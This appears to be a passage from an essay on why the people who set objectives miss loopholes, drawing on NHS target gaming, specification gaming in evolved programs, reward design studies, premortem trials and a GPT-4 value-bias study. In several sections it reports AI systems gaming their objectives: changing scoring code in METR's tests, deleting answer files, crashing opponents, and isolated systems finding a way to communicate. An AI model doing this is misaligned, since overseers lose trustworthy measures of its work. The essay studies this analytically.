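From 2001 the Department of Health in England gave every hospital organisation an annual star rating, and managers with poor results risked losing their jobs. One target was for patients to spend less than four hours in the emergency department. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) examined how hospitals responded to this and other targets.

The share of patients who spent more than four hours in emergency departments fell from 23 percent in 2002 to 5.3 percent between April and June 2004, although more people were using the departments. Government auditors found evidence that shorter stays had made patients more satisfied, so some of the improvement was real. But for 2004/05, hospitals recorded 96 percent of patients as staying no more than four hours, while only 77 percent of patients in a survey said they had.

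Some hospitals brought in extra staff while the government was measuring their performance, and some cancelled operations. Others left patients in ambulances outside until they were confident of seeing them within the four-hour target. Suppose a patient arrives at noon and the department can't finish treating her until five o'clock. If she comes straight in, the hospital records five hours and misses the target. If she spends the first hour and a half in the ambulance, the hospital records three and a half hours, although she still leaves at five and the ambulance can't answer another call while she waits in it.

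A separate target was to move emergency patients from a trolley to a hospital bed within 12 hours. One response was to put the trolleys in hallways and call them beds.

Bevan and Hood write that the government "chose to ignore" such problems. Nobody systematically checked the data, even though much of it came from the hospitals being judged. Bevan and Hood note that a suspicious observer might conclude that ministers preferred not to look. Warnings were available. Economists had described as early as 1958 how Soviet factory managers manipulated their production targets. In the 1980s the economist Charles Goodhart had argued that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government relies on it for control.

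Ministers must therefore have known that targets encourage manipulation, but they could have known this without thinking of the ambulances. A general warning about cheating doesn't specify that the clock should start when the ambulance arrives. The graduate students in Engelmann and Gettys's study likewise thought of nearly every category of action but only a small share of the specific actions. The government probably accepted the general risk of manipulation but overlooked some of the forms it took.

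Family doctors had a target of seeing patients within 48 hours. During the 2005 election campaign, a voter told Tony Blair, the prime minister, that many practices therefore refused to book appointments more than 48 hours ahead. According to Bevan and Hood, this apparently left him at a loss. He had a unit that monitored targets for him, so either it had not heard of these refusals or it had not told him.

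In the cited studies, between 7 and 33 percent of organisations seemed to be manipulating their figures. An official who assumed honest behaviour would have been right about most hospitals and most schools in Chile.

### Falling towers and empty lists

Hospital managers' sense of decency may stop them from using an option even when they see it, but a computer program that searches for high scores has no such restraint. *Specification gaming* is the term for a machine-learning system scoring well on its written objective in a way its designers did not intend.

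*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 stories from researchers who breed designs inside a computer. The researcher writes a formula, called a *fitness function*, that scores each design. The computer copies the best designs with small random changes, scores the copies, and repeats this for many generations. The researcher gets whatever scores well, as Wade did when he selected his beetles only by their number.

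In 1994 Karl Sims wanted to breed simulated creatures that could walk. He scored them by their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. The creatures became tall and rigid and fell over, instead of growing useful legs. If a tower 10 metres high with its weight spread evenly topples without slipping, its middle starts 5 metres up and ends up about 5 metres to one side. Its average speed over the ten seconds is then about 0.5 metres a second, which beats a creature that shuffles at 0.2. Some of Sims's creatures added a somersault to get further. He solved the problem by letting each creature settle before the scoring began.

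Peter Krcah, who built on Sims's work, had the same trouble twice when he tried to produce creatures that jumped. He first scored them by how high their centre of gravity rose above the ground, and some became tall towers that stood still. To prevent this, he changed the score to how far the creature's lowest block got from the ground. This produced a creature with a heavy head on a long thin pole, which kicked off and fell head first, swinging its foot high into the air. Its score was nearly ten times better than before, and Krcah was surprised again.

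A program called GenProg uses the same method to repair faulty software. Its user writes tests that a working program should pass, and GenProg breeds altered versions that pass as many as possible. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs gave it a faulty program for sorting numbers, with tests that checked whether the output was in order. Given 7, 3 and 5, for example, a program that returned 3, 7 and 5 would fail because 7 comes before 5. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed because it contained no numbers in the wrong order. To rule this out, the tests also needed to check that the output contained the same numbers as the input.

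Lehman and colleagues point out that people write such tests with human programmers in mind. A programmer who handed in an empty list would know it was useless and could expect trouble for it. The test writers relied on that, probably without noticing. Of these stories, this one comes closest to showing a norm that kept people from noticing an option. It could equally show the ordinary habit of assuming that others will read an instruction as it was meant.

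### Expert designers and AI testers

These stories come from the people who were surprised, but experts have also been observed in a controlled study. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues asked experts to write reward functions, the formulas that set how many points a learning system gets for what it does. The experts tended to judge how good each situation was on its own. But the systems are trained to maximize their total points over time, so rewards that look sensible individually can lead to the wrong behaviour.

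Suppose a designer wants a robot to go through a door. She gives it 1 point for each second it spends beside the door, to encourage it to get close, and 20 points for going through, which ends the task. If the robot has a minute, it can earn 60 points by standing beside the door. The designer missed this because she compared being beside the door with going through it and forgot to add up the points for each second. Moral dislike can't explain her mistake, since nobody has moral feelings about a robot standing beside a door.

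METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that some models had cheated in its tests, for example by changing the scoring code.

Testers can be surprised by something they had already thought of. Suppose they isolate several AI systems from one another, and the systems find a way to communicate anyway. The testers must have thought that contact might cause problems, or they would not have isolated the systems, but they mistakenly trusted the safeguard to prevent it.

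### Surprises that break no norm

Only some of these surprises bear on the idea that norms keep options out of mind, because the option must be one the author would have thought wrong or improper.

| What scored well | Would a person doing it break a norm? | Evidence about what the author foresaw |
|---|---|---|
| Farming rats for their tails | Yes, by French standards | No known precautions, and anger afterwards |
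| Handing in tails from farmed pigs | Yes | Staff said they had expected some cheating |
| Buying a second car | No | Penalties covered fake plates only |
| Leaving patients in ambulances | Yes | General warnings about targets, but no known warning about this |
| Refusing to book appointments in advance | Hardly | The question apparently baffled the prime minister |
| Returning an empty list | Yes, if a programmer passed it off as a repair | Authors wrote the tests with human programmers in mind |
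| Standing beside a door (invented example) | No | None |

Many of the stories about digital evolution involve solutions that people overlooked because they were unfamiliar, not because they were offensive. One search for better camera and telescope lenses produced a system that met every written requirement and was twice as good as earlier solutions, but one of its lenses was over 20 metres thick. In another, physicists wanted arrangements of carbon atoms with low energy, and the computer put all the atoms in the same place. Lehman and colleagues write that experts find such solutions so ridiculous or unexpected that they "did not think to exclude" them. The experts missed the thick lens because they had never worked with one like it.

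Other stories in the collection describe behavior that looks more like cheating and would get a student in trouble if done on purpose. In one experiment, programs earned points for producing output close to the right answers, which were stored in files. One program deleted the files, and the test then gave every program full marks. In a tic-tac-toe tournament on an unlimited board, one entry won many games by making moves extremely far away. Its opponents crashed when they ran out of memory trying to represent such a large board.

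Both kinds of surprise are easy to find, so a general failure to think of unusual options could explain them all. Lehman and colleagues add that researchers develop better intuitions with experience, though they are still surprised. This also points to familiarity as the explanation, because years of watching simulated creatures fall over would teach a researcher to expect it but would be unlikely to change how she feels about cheating.

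### The options that nobody recorded

These records can't show whether authors miss norm-violating options more often than harmless ones, because they leave out the options that authors foresaw. If Sims had foreseen the falling towers, he would have let his creatures settle from the start, and the case would not have been recorded.

Suppose a set of objectives has 200 norm-violating loopholes and 50 harmless ones, and the people who wrote the objectives overlook 10 percent of each kind. The record would then show 20 norm-violating surprises and 5 harmless ones. A reader might conclude that people are especially likely to overlook norm-violating loopholes, even though these writers overlooked both kinds at the same rate.

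People who retell these stories select among them again. Lehman and colleagues chose their 32 from 90 submissions and describe the result as a collection of greatest hits. They say researchers seldom publish such surprises, partly because they got in the way of the question being studied and partly because papers usually report only the experiments that worked. Among bounty schemes, the failures become famous. Vann's article on Hanoi attracted little notice until 2012, when the Freakonomics podcast was looking for schemes that had backfired, and economists then began to cite it. The podcast's best-known example, about people in Delhi who bred cobras for a British bounty, has no date or named official.

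The people who respond to an objective also outnumber those who write it. Suppose that anyone who hears about a rat bounty has a 1 in 1,000 chance of thinking of a rat farm, whatever their morals. Among ten officials, the chance that at least one thinks of it is 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or about 1 percent. Among 10,000 residents, it is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.99 percent. Once one resident has the idea, the others only have to copy it. The economist Steven Levitt told Freakonomics that he probably wouldn't have been smart enough to start breeding rats himself, but hoped he would have been quick to follow a neighbour who did.

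A computer search widens the gap between the options tried and the options imagined. A search that scores 300 designs in each of 100 generations tries 30,000, while the researcher may have imagined a dozen. Its results would surprise even an unbiased researcher, so surprise is no evidence of distaste. Real officials and researchers may still be biased, since distaste may be one reason they are so unlikely to think of a rat farm.

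Hindsight makes the people who wrote these objectives look worse than they were, and Lehman and colleagues ask readers to allow for it. Farming rats seems an obvious response to a payment for rat tails mainly to people who have already heard of it being done. A record would be fairer if the people who wrote an objective listed every way they could think of to score well on it before anyone else tried. The options that later turned up could then be sorted into four groups by whether they broke a norm and whether they were on the list.

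## Trials of methods for finding the missing options

An official who wants to list every way a school could raise its average score has to think beyond obvious options such as tutoring. Researchers have tested several methods for finding missing options, using problems about cars, epidemics and torpedoes rather than schools. The results also help explain why people leave options out. If people list more options when told to keep going, they had stopped too early, and if they list more when they can answer anonymously, they had probably been holding some back.

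### An "all other" line

A simple precaution is to end a list with a line for anything it leaves out. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, tested whether people use such a line properly. A *fault tree* is a diagram that sorts the ways a system could fail into branches. Theirs covered the reasons a car might not start, with six named branches and a seventh for all other problems. Participants estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch.

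Some participants saw a tree of possible causes of failure with three branches missing. If they had noticed the gap, they would have added the missing branches' share to "other". For example, students who saw the full tree attributed 19.5 percent of failures to the starting system, 14.4 percent to the ignition, 5.1 percent to mischief and 7.8 percent to other problems. Students who saw the tree without the first three branches should therefore have put 46.8 percent under "other", but they put only 14 percent there. The figures come from Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*.

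| Who saw the shortened tree | Missing branches | What "other" should have received | What it received |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| 16 car mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 44.1% | 21.5% |

The mechanics averaged about 15 years of experience but did only somewhat better than the students. The instructions had warned everyone that the named branches probably didn't cover all possibilities. An official whose memo lists tutoring, practice papers and "other responses" may also give the last item far too little weight.

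The missing causes may not have come to mind, but Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, considered two other explanations. People may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or they may trust that whoever drew the tree included everything important. That trust would be like a teacher's assumption that the authority's request already covers what the authority wants. Russo and Kolzow varied how believable the tree's cover story was and separately asked people to come up with causes. They concluded that failing to think of causes was a widespread problem and that uncertainty about the branches added to it.

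Mischief is the only branch that clearly involves somebody breaking a norm. The researchers never removed it on its own, so the results can't show whether people overlook vandalism more easily than mechanical faults. They could have tested this by hiding only mischief from one group and only engine problems from another, since engine problems had a similar share, 7.6 percent.

### Objectives that people recognise but don't list

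People also overlook their own objectives. In *Generating Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2008), participants listed their objectives for an important decision of their own. In three studies, they omitted nearly half of the objectives they later identified as relevant, and they considered the omitted ones almost as important as those they had listed. *Generating Objectives* reports the same pattern in a strategic decision at a high-tech company.

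This fits poorly with the idea that people search in order of preference. If they did, the objectives they missed should have mattered much less to them than the ones they found. However, participants may have overrated the missing objectives because it is easy to agree with a sensible goal once someone suggests it. The finding is also about objectives rather than options, although people seem to omit options at a similar rate. Siebert and Keeney (2015), in *Creating More and Better Alternatives for Decisions Using Objectives*, found that people identified fewer than half of their alternatives when the full set wasn't obvious.

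Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the generation of decision objectives*, then tested ways to help people list their objectives in three experiments. They gave people sample objectives, gave them the names of categories of objectives, or challenged them to do better, with or without a warning that important objectives were missing. Category names and the challenge with a warning helped most, increasing the number of objectives without lowering their quality.

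The warning's success suggests that people stop too early because they believe their list is complete. Category names also helped, which suggests that people need cues to recall ideas they already have. Neither explanation involves people disliking the options they miss.

The warning would be very useful in a study of norms because it doesn't describe the missing options. Unlike a reminder that not everyone has to sit the test, it therefore doesn't hint that the exclusion is allowed. If teachers then listed harmless options they had missed but still left out the exclusion, familiarity and early stopping alone couldn't explain the omission. Teachers might still think of the exclusion and not report it, so they would have to answer anonymously. A category name such as "changes to who sits the test" would be a much stronger hint than the warning.

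### Explaining a failure before it happens

In a *premortem*, team members assume that their plan has already failed and explain why. Each member writes down reasons alone, and then they take turns reading them out. The psychologist Gary Klein, who popularised the method, recommended it in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007) mainly because people are reluctant to voice their doubts while planning a project.

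Collins's *The premortem* retells one of Klein's examples, in which a team was developing software to help the military plan air campaigns. During the premortem, a previously silent member pointed out that the software would run too slowly on laptops in the field. The developers already had a shortcut that solved the problem but had been reluctant to mention it. The premortem worked here because it got people to say what they already knew.

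Klein cited a study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington (1989) as evidence that the method also improves thinking. According to Collins, people in that study gave about 30 percent more reasons for an event when they imagined it had certainly happened than when they considered that it might happen. Klein described this as a 30 percent improvement in people's ability to identify reasons *correctly*, but Mitchell and colleagues did not assess the quality of the reasons.

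Thinking of 30 percent more ideas makes little difference if they come from the same kind of search. In the earlier invented example, a teacher who thought of four actions had a one in 2,500 chance of thinking of the exclusion. With 30 percent more actions, or 5.2, her chance would be about one in 1,900. Imagining a definite outcome would help her much more if it changed what she searched for.

Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins tested the premortem in 2010 in a five-condition study of 178 university students, who assessed a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. Collins reports that students who imagined the plan had failed lost about twice as much confidence in it as students who listed pros and cons or only cons. They also regained the most confidence after suggesting improvements.

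Losing confidence is useful for a team that is too sure of itself, but it doesn't show that the students found a flaw they would otherwise have missed. A later experiment has the same problem. Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, asked 53 students to assess a university's plan to make everyone change their email password within five days of a possible security breach. One group imagined that the plan had completely failed, another that it had completely succeeded, and a third did an unrelated task. Only the group that imagined failure differed in confidence from the group that did the unrelated task. In a second experiment with 43 students, premortems by groups and by individuals had similar effects. Keysor and colleagues concluded that the method led to better ideas, but the results they reported were about confidence and how well students felt they understood the plan.

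A study by Gallop and Bischoff (2016) is more informative because they assessed the ideas themselves. Working in teams of four to six, 101 experienced programme managers and engineers had 45 minutes to identify the risks of adding a proximity fuse to a torpedo that previously had only a contact fuse. Some teams used a premortem and others used ordinary brainstorming. Senior faculty members then rated the risks without knowing which method each team had used. According to Collins, premortem teams found significantly more risks that were both creative and plausible.

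The scenario came from a real project whose planners had missed some serious risks. Premortem teams were also better at identifying those risks, so the method seems able to find risks that real planners overlook. But the 101 participants formed only about 20 teams, so a few good teams could have changed the result considerably. Participants also worked in teams throughout, so we can't tell whether the premortem gave them new ideas or made them more willing to mention ideas they already had.

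In the school example, what the official finds depends largely on which failure she imagines. If she assumes that the average didn't rise, she will think of poor tutors and bored pupils. The exclusion won't occur to her because it makes the average rise. She would do better to assume that the average reached 70 although no pupil had learned anything, and ask how the school did it. Tutoring can't explain that result, so she would have to look for other explanations. None of these trials used a failure like this, in which a plan meets its stated objective but defeats its purpose.

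### Sincere and assigned dissent

Some organisations appoint a *devil's advocate*, a member who argues against the majority regardless of their own opinion. In 2001 the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues compared this with sincere dissent. Groups produced more and better solutions when one member really disagreed than when a member had been told to disagree.

Preference-filtered search could explain the difference, since a sincere dissenter wants something different and therefore thinks of different options. A devil's advocate may argue for the other side but still search by the majority's preferences. The other members may also have thought harder because they took a sincere objection more seriously. To separate these explanations, an experimenter could have an assigned advocate repeat a sincere dissenter's arguments word for word. If the group then did as well as with the sincere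 dissenter, the arguments would matter more than the sincerity.

If the first explanation is right, the official would have reason to consult someone who really wants to raise the average by any means, such as a head teacher whose school is about to close. That person may not answer honestly, so a former head teacher with nothing left to lose might be a better choice.

No published trial appears to have tested whether *red teams*, groups that examine a plan from an opponent's side, find more norm-violating options than ordinary reviewers do. In an Atlantic Council article, a former red team leader reports using premortems in a couple of dozen reviews of American military concepts between 2002 and 2007. He writes that the team and its sponsors learned something new every time. He had no comparison group, however, and the sponsors might have learned something from any fresh reader.

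The other trials also did not measure norm-violating options separately. Researchers counted objectives, reasons or risks, or measured confidence, and the only clear case of a norm violation in their materials is the fault tree's mischief branch. A premortem team could have suggested that someone might lie about the torpedo tests, but researchers would have counted that in the same list of creative and plausible risks as a faulty wire. The trials therefore show that people can find more of what they miss, but not whether norm-violating options are harder to find than others.

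### Asking a language model

An official could also ask a language model for the list. A model doesn't get tired after four ideas and has no pupils of its own to sympathize with, but its answers may be biased in the same direction as a person's. *Exploring Value Biases* (Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues, 2024) tested whether GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, tends to give answers closer to the ideal than to the average. It adapted experiments in which the first number that comes to people's minds lies between what is typical and what is good.

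For each of 36 topics, they separately asked GPT-4 for the average, for the ideal, and for the first number that came to mind. They measured the shift like this:

shift = (average − sample) × sign(average − ideal) / |average − ideal|

The sign is +1 if the average is above the ideal and −1 if it is below. A shift of 0 means the sample equals the average, and a shift of 1 means it equals the ideal. For the number of lies a person tells in a week, GPT-4 gave an average of 8.46, an ideal of 0 and a sample of 3.5. The shift is (8.46 − 3.5) / 8.46, or about 0.59.

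The sample was on the ideal side of the average for 24 of the 36 topics (p = 0.033). However, most of the samples were close to 3, whatever the topic. GPT-4 gave 3.2 for hours of sleep in a night and 3.7 for calories in a day, even though its own average for calories was 2,400. By the averages and ideals that Sivaprasad and colleagues list, a program that always answered 3 would have been on the ideal side for 26 topics. This experiment is therefore poor evidence that GPT-4's samples were biased toward the ideal.

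The next experiment is much better because the researchers invented its topic, a hobby called "glubbing". They gave GPT-4 the weekly glubbing hours of 100 people, drawn from a distribution with a mean of 45. In one version, glubbing was healthy and longer hours earned better grades. In another, it was unhealthy and shorter hours earned better grades. Over 100 runs of each version, GPT-4's first number averaged 46.7 when glubbing was good and 36.5 when it was bad, although it could estimate the true average well in both cases. The first number did not shift significantly when grades were absent or random.

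In a third experiment, GPT-4 rated descriptions of things such as teachers, dogs and hospitals. For 39 of 46 descriptions, its rating of how typical the example was leaned towards the ideal. But that rating combined answers to three questions, one of which was whether the description was a "good example", so the word "good" may explain some of the lean.

Sivaprasad and colleagues suggest that models may acquire some notion of value by learning to predict large amounts of text. If people mostly write about options they would consider, that text will contain far more about tutoring than about sending weak pupils home. A model trained on it could then leave out the same options people do, without having any feelings about the pupils. The glubbing result fits this idea, but moving a number by a few hours is very different from leaving out a plan.

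GPT-4 may also overlook different options than people do. Across the first set of topics, its shifts were uncorrelated with those of human participants (r = −0.02), though this may only be because so many of the answers were near 3. GPT-4's ideals were also stricter. It gave an ideal of zero for 19 topics, while people did so for one. For example, people thought the ideal share of high school students drinking under age was about 14 percent.

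Another problem is that asking a model repeatedly may not produce new ideas. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) traces this to the further training that teaches models to follow instructions, which leaves them unable to give varied answers one at a time, even when they can describe the whole range.

Suppose a model estimates that 2 percent of schools would send weak pupils home. If it answered each request for "one thing a school might do" by picking a school at random, the official would have a 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 percent, chance of seeing that response at least once in 50 requests. If it always returns the most likely answer, she will get tutoring all 50 times. She would do better to ask once for a long list of responses with a probability beside each, which is called *verbalized sampling*.

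She could also give the model a reason to search differently. The models in the 2025 and 2026 studies of loopholes evidently could produce norm-violating options, at least when the prompt supplied a goal that such options served. But no published test appears to have given a current model an innocent objective, such as raising an average, and counted the norm-violating options it listed unprompted. A model may also decline to write down an option it could easily produce, like the teacher who thought of the exclusion and kept quiet, so such a test would need to distinguish options the model refused to list from those it failed to find.
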